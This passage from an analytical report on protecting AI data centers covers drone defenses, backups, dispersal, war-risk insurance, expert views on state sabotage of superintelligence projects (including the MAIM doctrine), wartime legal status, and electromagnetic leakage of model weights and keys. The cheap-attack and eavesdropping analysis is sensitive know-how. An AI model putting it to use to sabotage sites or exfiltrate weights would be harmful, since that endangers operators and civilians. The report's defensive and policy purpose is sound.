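Russia has also experimented with nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at critical sites. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many of these defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Rosneft had no product to sell, so its assessment is more credible than a vendor's assurance. Nets and metal barriers may still be worth having, because making a drone explode a few meters short of the equipment restores a little standoff.

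Some companies want to use drones to destroy other drones. Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup, plans to keep interceptors in sealed containers at data centers and other civilian sites, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). When sensors identify a threat, an interceptor would launch automatically and navigate by camera. One model is for slow, low targets and the other for fast ones. The company expected to start trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. The article describes the seller's plans and gives no test results. Under current law, a private US data center generally could not use the interceptors, and police could not hire the company to operate them.

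Strikes on military sites suggest that even serious air defenses let some attacks through, and few data centers could match the defenses of a military base. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press analysis of drone and missile strikes claimed by Iran or militias it backs. Through August, more than 115 strikes damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment. The analysis counts only strikes that did damage, so it cannot show what share of attacks the defenses stopped.

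### Backups and spare equipment

Backups have a better record than any of the drone defenses. They saved the data of many AWS and Yandex customers in real attacks, though the evidence comes from the two companies themselves.

The cost of storing a copy of data depends on its size. At an illustrative price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing a copy of a five-terabyte set of model weights would cost $125 a month, and storing a copy of the roughly 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers lost would cost $2.5 million a month.

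An unfinished training run needs to be backed up regularly. Its checkpoints are usually several times larger than the weights alone because they also record how each weight has been changing, but sending a 20-terabyte checkpoint to another region over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes. An operator that sent one every six hours would lose at most about six and a half hours of work if the building burned down, though it would still need somewhere to resume the run.

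Spare machines are much more expensive than spare copies. Reserving a tenth of a one-gigawatt site's capacity would tie up about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for such a site, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. It is cheaper to use the extra machines for work that can wait, such as low-priority research, and stop that work in an emergency. Spare power and cooling equipment costs less and may be enough after an attack like the one in Nashville, where the computers survived but the power failed. The spares need to be in a different building, or the same attack could destroy them.

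### Splitting the work among sites

In *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, the investor Todd Stein (2026) argues that owners should spread their capacity over several smaller sites. Each site would be a less attractive target, and losing one would interrupt less of the work. Stein accepts that a big site is cheaper to build and run but thinks the possible cost of an attack could outweigh the savings, though the argument includes no cost figures.

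The argument for dispersal depends heavily on whether attackers find small sites less attractive. Suppose every site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, whatever its size. A single $38 billion site has an expected loss of $380 million a year. Four sites worth $9.5 billion each have the same total expected loss, because each attack destroys a quarter as much but there are four times as many targets. The four sites also need four perimeters and four teams of guards.

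Dispersal can still be worthwhile for a company that could survive losing one site but not all its capacity. If attacks were independent, the chance of losing all four sites in one year would be 1 in 100 million. The real chance would be far higher, because an attacker who can reach one site can often reach the others, as Yandex and Amazon found.

The UAE is reportedly reviewing the plan for Stargate UAE. Splitting the campus among several sites in the country would limit the damage from a single strike, but every site would remain within Iran's range. Moving some capacity abroad would reduce that risk, but the UAE would have less control over that capacity.

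A web service is fairly easy to split across sites because its requests are independent. If one site fails, another can take over its users as long as it has spare capacity and an up-to-date copy of their data.

In the standard method of training a model, each machine processes some of the training data, and then the machines combine their results to update the weights before any of them can begin the next step. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and two sites have to send each other two bytes per weight after every step. That is two terabytes in each direction, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If the computing takes 10 seconds and the machines wait for the transfer, they are idle for more than 60 percent of the time. The distance between the sites adds very little delay by comparison.

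Operators can pay for faster links or have the sites exchange data less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same 16 seconds would add less than 2 percent to the computing time. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and combining them may give a worse result than exchanging data at every step.

Splitting a training run across two sites can also make it more fragile. If the run needs both sites to continue, an attack on either one stops it. Splitting adds resilience only if the training software can continue on the remaining machines, and each site needs a recent checkpoint in case the other is lost.

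### War-risk insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so owners in dangerous regions need separate war cover. The cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has been rising, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At the same invented 1 percent risk, an insurer would have to charge the $38 billion site at least $380 million a year to cover its expected payments. That is more than 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost of running such a site. A payout would help the owner rebuild, but it would not shorten the wait for new accelerators.

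## Expert assessments of who would attack and where to build

Few attacks are known, so planners have to rely partly on expert judgment. Two assessments from early 2025 predict that rival states will target the data centers used for the most advanced AI, but they differ on whether the owners should try to make such attacks fail.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the US could protect a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, spent a year on the study. They drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers.

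In November 2024 the Harrises joined former special forces operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a data center that housed AI clusters for a very large cloud company. They found that such sites are well protected against some threats and poorly protected against others. For example, it is often hard to photograph a data hall but easy to do something more harmful, which the public version of the report does not disclose. They attribute this to the lack of a common security framework, since builders mostly follow their customers' contracts.

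The Harrises claim that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. This claim combines two people's estimates. A special forces operator thought that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the parts. The data center's head of security, asked how long repairs would take, answered "A year? Six months at least." Elsewhere the Harrises put the budget at $20,000 to $30,000.

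The attack would not destroy the facility's full $2 billion value. If the equipment becomes obsolete over five years, six idle months would waste about a tenth of its value, or $200 million, which is still 10,000 times the cost of the attack.

Outsiders cannot check the claim because Harris and Harris blacked out the method, the component and many of the countermeasures. They say their sources asked them to keep the details secret, which is a good reason, but readers cannot judge whether guards would notice the attack in time or how many other sites share the weakness. The repair time is more believable than the cost, since many critical components are on back order for years and Amazon's recovery in the Gulf was also slow. The cost seems to cover only equipment, and the public version gives no chance of success. Even if only one attempt in ten worked, though, the equipment for ten attempts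 would cost just $200,000.

Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the Harrises also heard of a real attack on one component of a similar data center. Had it succeeded, it would have shut down the whole site for months. They did not name the site, so this claim is no easier to verify. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an outside expert, told TIME that Chinese intelligence services outmatch the defenses of US AI companies. But his example was hacking, so his comment is little evidence for the $20,000 figure.

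The weakness may be cheap to fix, since one operator said that simple add-ons would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Protecting a finished building against everything a state could do is much harder, and Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could turn out to be impossible to retrofit. The report therefore recommends that designers consult people who have carried out sabotage operations and test small prototypes, such as a group of eight GPUs, before building at full scale. Harris and Harris want enough security that the United States could tell who was behind an attack and credibly threaten to retaliate, but they do not expect anyone to build an impenetrable site.

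China is the attacker that worries these experts most. National security professionals they interviewed described a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and then China quietly sabotages the company while Chinese firms finish building their own. A data center owner would then face theft and damage from the same opponent. The former operators among the interviewees are well placed to judge how a state could attack a building, but less so to judge whether China's leaders would order an attack.

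### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason leaders might attack AI data centers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

They argue that a state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is relatively easy to sabotage. Every state then has to expect that others will disable its project if they consider it too dangerous, which makes an all-out race pointless. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes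 relations between the AI superpowers.

They expect a rival to spy first, then move to covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. If that failed, the rival could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary." As a precedent for preventive attack, they mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the case also shows how reluctant a government can be to strike.

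Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states put large AI data centers in remote areas, to keep city residents out of the crossfire if a rival strikes. They call this "city avoidance" and borrow the principle from the Cold War, when the superpowers kept missile silos and command posts far from major cities.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on data centers remaining vulnerable, because a state that could shield its project would no longer fear sabotage. Remote siting is therefore not meant to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their largest data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

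### Objections to the sabotage argument

A determined state might still bury its data centers to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that it would be very hard to expand and that rivals could still use hackers or insiders against it. Their argument is convincing for the world's largest supercomputer, which needs a huge amount of cooling, but weaker for a project that needs less hardware or can spread it over many sites. They concede that AI development may eventually become less centralized and hope that inspections would still work.

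A state could also misjudge how close its rival is to superintelligence, or mistake an accident for sabotage. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what they would do at each stage, and to let one another inspect data centers. Inspections would also help a rival avoid hitting sites that only run chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out inspections without revealing secrets, though the paper calls this speculative.

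Harris and Harris think that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. Washington might then not realize that an American company had crossed a line that alarmed Beijing, and could mistake sabotage for an unprovoked attack. Training runs also often go wrong on their own, which helps a saboteur escape notice but makes covert sabotage less useful as a deterrent, because a victim who blames a software bug learns nothing about the rival's resolve.

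Physical strikes carry the greatest risk of escalation. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out that most US and Chinese data centers will be on home soil. They expect this to protect the sites from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about escalation, and urge states to improve their cyberattack capabilities so that they can avoid physical strikes. If states follow that advice, standoff distance will be of little relevance to most sabotage between superpowers.

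Harris and Harris recommend almost the opposite policy. They want a superintelligence project to have strong security from the start and to work with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would provoke the attack its security was meant to withstand. They disagree mainly about whether China would tolerate a lasting American lead that it could not easily sabotage. The Harrises' approach is safer for the United States if China would tolerate that lead, but otherwise better defenses might only persuade China to strike before they were finished.

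The 2026 strikes do not show whether a state would attack data centers to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they hit data centers, and none of them gave that as a reason. There is also no public record of a state bombing a data center in the United States or China, although AI has advanced enormously since the paper appeared. Perhaps no project has alarmed a rival enough yet, or the sabotage has been covert, or states are more cautious than the theory assumes. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to be less cautious in future and thinks data centers will almost certainly be attacked even in conflicts short of war.

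### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict protects every object that is not a military objective. A data center becomes a military objective if it both makes an effective contribution to military action and offers an attacker a definite military advantage, in the circumstances at the time, from destroying, capturing or disabling it. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but the same basic rules bind them as customary law.

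According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, whether a data center is a lawful military target depends on how armed forces use it or plan to use it. A contract between Amazon and a military is not enough. Analyzing intelligence or running military AI there would be enough, but storing the personnel files of civilian park rangers would not.

Past use does not make a data center a target either. A data center that trained a language model before a war does not become a target merely because an army now runs the model elsewhere. This rule should protect many training campuses, though a campus could lose that protection if it began updating the model for military operations.

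The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a data center's status must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. The Guard should have established that role before striking.

Lawyers disagree about how harshly to judge those strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) treats a military role as a serious possibility but finds nothing in the public record to establish one, and The Intercept (2026) reports that nobody knows whether the sites were used for military work. They are less likely to have stored Pentagon data, because US rules require contractors to keep it in the United States or on military premises unless an official approves an exception. It is more plausible that they ran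 military AI, since running it near the fighting reduces delay. Attacking the sites was unlawful if no military was using them or was almost certain to use them.

Many militaries use commercial clouds. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives the example of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. If an army rents 5 of the 100 racks in a data hall, the whole building becomes a military objective under the prevailing view.

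The attacker still has to obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker may ignore damage to the 95 civilian racks because they are part of the same target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker has to count that damage. On either view, the attacker has to consider the people in and around the building. The attacker also has to count foreseeable deaths or injuries from the loss of a critical service, at a hospital for example, but not mere inconvenience.

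A data center can still be a military objective if an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, but destroying it then brings less military advantage, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive.

Lawyers have not agreed on whether the law protects data itself as an object. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether data could also be a lawful target, and notes that employees may lose their protection if they participate directly in hostilities. SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also wants governments and companies to take precautions so that the centers do not become targets.

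States have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. They can keep military work in separate buildings, or at least out of data centers that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and North Korea's 2017 attack on it did not affect civilian services.

Outsiders can seldom check what runs inside a data center, so an attacker can claim military use with little risk of being contradicted. President Zelensky made a similar claim when Ukraine was accused of hitting civilian warehouses in Russia, saying that they supplied parts for drone production. According to Just Security, the warehouses were lawful targets if that was true. In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) identify four major legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centers.

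If the two states were at peace, a physical strike to stop a superintelligence project would also need a justification under the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, and it would start an armed conflict. The attacker would then have to show that the data center had a real or firmly planned military use. Fear of what a future AI might make possible would probably be too speculative.

### Remote sites or city sites

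The strongest argument for a remote site is that it puts fewer people in danger. A typical new large data center has 32 homes per square mile around it, so about 10 homes would be within 500 meters of the site if they were spread evenly. In a city neighborhood with 5,000 homes per square mile, about 1,500 would be. A remote site can also have far more standoff distance. Vogt and Kollars describe a 13,000-acre campus in Montana. If it were square, its center would be 3.6 kilometers from the edge.

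The land around a large campus protects it well against a truck bomb but not against a missile, and a campus of that size attracts more capable attackers. Vogt and Kollars warn that such campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that satellites could easily spot a government project in the desert, and a rival could attack first.

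An attacker may also be more willing to strike a remote site because few civilians live nearby, which would make the strike easier to defend as proportionate and probably cause less outrage. Building away from cities therefore reduces the harm from each attack but could make an attack more likely. Suppose a strike in a city would kill 100 people and one in the desert would kill 2. The desert site would have to be 50 times as likely to be hit for the expected deaths to be equal. The remote site is almost certainly better for someone who cares mainly about lives, but this is less certain for an owner who cares mainly about keeping the computers running.

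The main argument for city sites is that they can be close to customers, repair crews and police. A company with many small urban sites also loses less when one goes down. Some attackers may hesitate to bomb a crowded neighborhood, but relying on that would be wrong because it uses the neighbors as a shield. It also would not stop an attacker who wanted to kill people or did not care about killing them. The Lowy Institute warns that data centers near urban centers put the population at risk.

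Decisions about where to build data centers are hard to reverse once war begins. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue that these peacetime decisions may determine the risk to civilians later. The ICRC, in *Before the fighting begins* (2026), likewise urges planners to consider civilians when they decide where to put military objectives. A commercial data center may not be a military objective when it opens, but a single contract to serve an army could make it one.

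### Building overseas

Companies build abroad because some countries offer cheap energy, quick permits, subsidies and investment, while projects in the United States face slow grid connections and local opposition. Brookings accepts that overseas sites can be commercially attractive and strategically useful, but it also points to risks other than physical attack. A host government may have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates. If much of America's AI capacity depended on one country, that country could use the dependence as leverage in a dispute, and the United States might feel obliged to defend the sites.

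Wars in the host region are a more direct danger. Brookings stresses that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the machines' physical safety. Vogt and Kollars report that a month after the first strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Middle East to remain risky for data centers long after the Iran war ends. It notes that a data center can't be moved, unlike the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. Customers may ask Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle to promise that the Gulf outages will not happen again, but the council doubts that any of them can reasonably promise that.

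An enemy may also prefer to capture a data center intact. Vogt and Kollars suggest that new AI sites in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to seize that part of the island. They think China is unlikely to attack Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many data centers in Johor, next to Singapore. But China could press the Malaysian government to cut off American companies' access during a regional war, which thick walls and wide grounds would not prevent.

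Foreign data centers can be safer for a country under attack. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's own policies and Western sanctions concentrated its systems at home. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from the Digital Economic Security Lab at Aalto University and Oxford, concludes that this left Russia more exposed than Ukraine when the two began striking each other's data centers. Ukraine had to trust its host countries, which was easier because it had friendly neighbors beyond the usual range of the fighting.

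## How equipment leaks signals and how far they carry

Eavesdropping on a data center is possible because every working circuit unintentionally emits weak radio signals. Physics limits how far these signals carry and how much information they can hold. These limits protect a complete set of model weights far better than they protect an encryption key.

### From switching currents to radio waves

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. In nearly all modern chips, current ideally flows only while a transistor changes state, so each step of a computation draws short bursts of current. The changing current creates a changing magnetic field around the wire, which in turn creates a changing electric field, and some of the energy travels away as an electromagnetic wave.

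A clock signal, which in a modern processor rises and falls billions of times a second, synchronizes the bursts. A square-shaped signal like this is the sum of a wave at the clock's frequency and weaker waves at multiples of it, called harmonics. Wim van Eck's 1985 paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* explains that the harmonics contain less energy at higher frequencies, but circuits radiate high frequencies more effectively, so the emissions can stay about equally strong up to several hundred megahertz.

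A conductor radiates best when its length is a sizable fraction of the signal's wavelength. At 1 gigahertz the wavelength is 30 centimeters, so a circuit board or a short cable can radiate better than a chip two centimeters wide and may be the main antenna. Power cables can also radiate signals they were not meant to carry.

### How data changes a clock signal

The bursts of current depend on the data, so they leak information directly, but they are faint and overlap with everything else the chip is doing. *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, an IBM study from the early 2000s by Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, found that a second kind of leak is often easier to pick up. Circuits packed closely together affect one another, so the data slightly alters a strong, regular signal such as the clock. The clock signal then carries the data outward, much as an AM radio station's carrier wave carries music.

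Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, tested this with programs that alternated between two activities about 43,000 times a second. The memory clock's emission grew stronger when a program used the memory heavily, because the clock drove more switching, and weakened when the program worked inside the processor. A receiver then picks up the clock's own frequency and two weaker signals, 43 kilohertz above and below it. These side signals contain the pattern of activity. A real program is less regular, so its pattern is harder to read.

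The strongest signals of this kind came from voltage regulators, memory clocks and the regular refreshing that preserves data in memory. A regulator's signal follows the power use of the part it supplies, so someone could measure that power use from a distance. The signals from the processor's clock were weak and did not measurably change with its activity. A strong signal can therefore reveal only how busy the memory is, not which numbers the processor is multiplying. The computers in these tests are more than ten years old, so today's accelerators may behave differently.

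The data a chip processes can also change its clock speed. Agrawal and colleagues tested a smart card that varied its clock to make eavesdropping harder. The clock tended to run slower when one particular bit was 1, so the countermeasure leaked data.

Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018) showed that in chips with a built-in Bluetooth or WiFi radio, noise from the computing part can mix with the radio signal, which the chip then amplifies and broadcasts. This matters more for phones and other wireless devices than for accelerators, which have no radio transmitter on the chip.

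### Leaks along cables and pipes

Signals can also leave a building along metal. The equipment's changing electromagnetic field induces small currents in nearby power cables, telephone lines and water pipes, which may carry the signals much farther than air does. *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in 1972 and declassified in 2007, puts the range at half a mile or more through the air and a mile or more along conductors. It does not specify which machines leaked that far or how much of their data anyone could recover.

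A conducted signal can travel farther than a radiated one because a cable guides it along a line instead of letting it spread in every direction. Wide grounds around a data center therefore weaken a radiated signal much more reliably than a conducted one.

Power lines can leak data in two ways. The machine's power demand may vary with the data, as in old cipher machines whose line voltage varied with the number of rotors turning. The supply current can also carry faint high-frequency signals. Agrawal and colleagues extracted one from a smart card's power line that showed three separate rounds of encryption. The magnetic field around a GPU's power cable also changes with the chip's workload, though *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recorded it from only a few millimeters away.

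Power cables, grounding wires and metal coolant pipes can carry leaked signals out of a data hall. If the inspectable space ends at the hall's wall, it excludes the places where a neighbor could reach these cables and pipes. This is a particular concern in a shared city building, where several tenants may use the same electrical system. Optical fiber carries light, so it does not conduct these signals unless the cable also contains metal. Filters can block much of the remaining leakage.

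### The wartime discovery

Engineers first noticed signal leakage in an electromechanical device from the Bell Telephone company, which the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teletype messages during World War II. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs, the company's research arm, saw a spike on an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory each time the device moved forward a step. Closer study showed that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message.

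The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this kind of eavesdropping would work outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers ran the first field demonstration from a building on Varick Street in Manhattan, about 80 feet (24 meters) across the road from a military code room. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had worked out roughly 75 percent of the text.

Bell then built a shielded version of the device, but the Signal Corps rejected it because it overheated and was hard to maintain. The Corps instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. That zone extends only 50 feet from its center, less than the distance at which Bell's engineers had just succeeded.

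The military largely forgot the matter until 1951, when the CIA read text from the same device a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Under a new policy, code rooms that could not get a waiver had to either control the area within 200 feet (61 meters) in every direction or run at least ten teletype machines at once so that the signals would hide one another. According to NSA, the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary" and based on the largest zone that most stations could manage, though officials also believed that interception from farther away would be extremely difficult. Many of Virginia's data centers are less than 200 feet from homes.

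Guards also have to be able to search the zone. In 1962 a US officer in Japan was checking the 200 feet around a small code room when he found a hidden antenna at a hospital perhaps 100 feet away. The Japanese government controlled the hospital, and the antenna was gone by the next day.

The NSA blacked out whole passages of its history, and the emission limits in military TEMPEST standards remain classified. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) asked Congress's auditors to investigate the threat that leaked signals pose to government, companies and the public. The auditors last reviewed the issue in 1986 and did not assess whether the government's protection worked.

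### From picture tubes to digital cables

Van Eck's 1985 experiments made the danger public by showing that a slightly modified television set could display the contents of someone else's computer screen. Screens of that time used cathode-ray tubes and amplified the picture signal to several hundred volts, so they radiated strongly. Van Eck got a clear picture from about 50 meters away if the screen had a plastic case, and from about 10 meters if the case was metal. The paper's longer ranges, 1 kilometer and 200 meters, are estimates for better conditions.

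Flat panels have since replaced picture tubes, and digital cables have replaced most analog ones. The newer equipment still leaks readable signals, though many people assumed its lower voltages made it safe. *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (Kuhn, 2004) describes reading text from a laptop 10 meters away, through three plasterboard walls. The signal came mainly from the cable that fed the screen. Reading a modern display takes more signal processing than van Eck needed, but Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* points out that the hardware is no longer restricted to well-funded spies.

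These experiments show that ordinary commercial equipment can leak readable data across several rooms. They are weaker evidence about data halls, where few machines have a screen. A display also repeats the same picture 60 or more times a second, which gives an eavesdropper many chances to record it, while servers seldom repeat a signal so exactly. Still, Agrawal and colleagues detected revealing signals from a server with an encryption accelerator up to 40 feet (12 meters) away.

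Equipment that meets the normal rules on radio interference can still be eavesdropped on. Those rules protect a neighbor's radio and television reception, so they only require emissions to be much weaker than a broadcast. An eavesdropper can choose a quiet frequency, where only background noise masks the signal. Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, calculated that the civilian limits would have to be about 61 dB stricter to protect displays, a factor of more than a million in power. Under ideal conditions, a device that meets the civilian limits could emit pulses detectable kilometers away.

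### Near and far field

Close to a source, in the near field, much of the energy flows back and forth between the circuit and the space around it. Farther out, in the far field, the energy travels away as a wave. A common formula for the boundary between them is:

R = 2D² / λ

R is the distance from the source, D is the source's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a GPU chip 2.5 centimeters across that emits at 2.565 gigahertz. The wavelength is about 12 centimeters, so the far field starts about 1 centimeter from the chip.

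They caution that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the source were a circuit board 30 centimeters long, the same formula would put the near-field boundary at about 1.5 meters. The formula also works best for sources larger than the wavelength, and this chip is only about a fifth of a wavelength across. Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler rule and treat everything within one wavelength, here about 12 centimeters, as the near field.

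The boundary between the near field and the far field matters because a small probe in the near field can pick out the signal from one part of a chip, while an antenna in the far field receives the signals from all the parts together. An experiment with a probe resting on a chip is therefore weak evidence of what someone could learn from the next room.

Fields also weaken faster with distance in the near field. The magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so the signal is 60 dB weaker for a listener ten times as far away. Voltage regulator signals at a few hundred kilohertz have wavelengths of around a kilometer, so the near field can cover an entire building. A regulator's signal may therefore fade quickly in open air, though it may still travel along a cable.

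### Distance, walls and city noise

In the far field, with nothing in the way, a signal weakens by 20 × log10(d₂/d₁) decibels when a listener moves from distance d₁ to distance d₂. A tenfold increase in distance therefore weakens the signal by 20 dB, whether from 1 meter to 10 or from 100 meters to 1,000. An owner who already has a wide site needs far more land to gain the next 20 dB.

Buildings change this rule. In an office with ordinary walls, a 900-megahertz signal loses about 33 dB when the distance increases tenfold, according to a model Kuhn cites. In a corridor the loss is about 18 dB, slightly less than in open air, because the walls guide the wave. A concrete block wall 20 centimeters thick weakens the signal by only about 7 dB. Measured losses for whole buildings range from 5 to 45 dB, and Kuhn recommends that designers count on no more than 5.

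In Kuhn's laptop test, moving the antenna from 3 meters to 10 meters away, with three walls in between, weakened the signal by 18 dB. Distance alone accounts for about 10 dB, which leaves between 2 and 3 dB for each wall.

One advantage of a city site is that radio noise from other equipment helps hide its signals. Kuhn puts this noise about 10 dB higher in cities than at a quiet rural site, so a listener 10 meters away in a city gets about as clear a signal as one 30 meters away in the countryside. But a rural campus with 300 meters of controlled space is still about 20 dB better off than a city building with 10 meters, because it gains almost 30 dB from distance and loses about 10 dB to its quieter surroundings. This calculation assumes that the city listener is outdoors. A listener in the next room may be only 3 meters away, and the building may block some of the city's noise.

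The servers in a data hall also produce noise that can mask one another's signals. *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), lists this masking as a side benefit of cloud computing. Running ten teletype machines at once relied on the same idea. But van Eck found that putting many screens in one room did not reliably hide any of them, because even two screens of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies. Thousands of servers may hide one another better than a roomful of screens did, but an owner should measure this before relying on it.

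### Averaging repeated signals

Averaging many traces of the same computation recovers some of this loss. When two traces line up, the wanted signal has the same shape in both, so its voltage doubles and its power quadruples. Random noise differs between the traces, so its power only doubles. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore doubles, a gain of 3 dB. For N traces the gain is:

10 × log10(N) dB

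Averaging 100 traces improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB, enough to offset the loss from a tenfold increase in distance in open air. Offsetting the loss from a hundredfold increase takes 10,000 traces. If the computation repeated once a second, the listener would need less than two minutes to collect 100 traces and almost three hours to collect 10,000. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 traces for each input in their GPU experiment, which gains about 27 dB and offsets the loss from a roughly 22-fold increase in distance.

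These figures are the best possible results. Reaching them requires the computation to repeat with the same data and the listener to align the traces precisely, which is hard if the machine's timing drifts. Averaging also does not remove interference that repeats in step with the signal. A server that answers a different request each time repeats few computations exactly, while one that keeps using the same encryption key may perform millions of related computations.

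A better antenna also helps the listener. Kuhn's proposed limits for displays allow 16 dB for a concealable antenna and 15 dB for averaging 32 repeats of the signal. Together, these gains would let a listener receive the same signal from about 35 times as far away, so one that is too weak for a simple receiver may still be strong enough for a spy.

### How much information can get through

The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without errors:

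C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the frequency band the listener receives), and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The formula assumes random noise of equal strength across the band.

If a thousand servers at the same distance radiate equally strongly and only one is of interest, a listener faces a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.001. With a bandwidth of 1 megahertz, at most about 1,440 bits a second could then get through. At that rate, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 176 years, but a 256-bit key would take less than a fifth of a second.

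When a signal is this weak, the limit is nearly proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. So if the noise stays the same, each tenfold increase in distance in open air cuts the rate by a factor of a hundred.

| Distance | Highest rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 1,440 bits a second | 0.2 seconds | 176 years |
| 10 times as far | 14 bits a second | 18 seconds | 17,600 years |
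| 100 times as far | 0.14 bits a second | 30 minutes | 1.76 million years |

Averaging does not get around this limit, because repeats contain no new information. Averaging a thousand repeats would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.001 to 1 and the limit to a million bits a second. But the listener would have to receive everything a thousand times, which leaves 1,000 useful bits a second, fewer than the original 1,440.

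The times in the table are minimums, and a real theft would probably take much longer. Reaching the limit requires encoding the data in the best possible way, which a chip that leaks by accident does not do. Much of its signal also reveals nothing secret. If only one ten-thousandth of the possible rate at the starting distance were useful, stealing the key would still take only half an hour, but stealing the terabyte would take 1.76 million years.

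With a wider band of 50 megahertz and the same signal-to-noise ratio, capturing the terabyte would take about three and a half years instead of 176. Listening to many accelerators at once could shorten this further if they leaked different parts of the weights and the listener could tell their signals apart. Neither condition is easy to meet in a crowded data hall, but 176 years is not a guaranteed minimum because it depends on the assumptions.

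A short secret such as a key is also more exposed because a machine may reuse it, so a listener who misses part of it can try again. Someone who recovers most of a key can guess the remaining bits and test the result. Owners can limit this exposure by changing keys often. A model's weights stay the same while the model is in service, but a thief would need a great many of them.

Some valuable secrets fall between these two sizes. A model's basic design, such as the number and width of its layers, takes very little data to describe. Horvath and colleagues also point out that when a developer adapts a public model by changing a small set of weights, a thief needs only the changes. At 1,440 bits a second, 100 megabytes of changes would take at least 6.4 days to steal.

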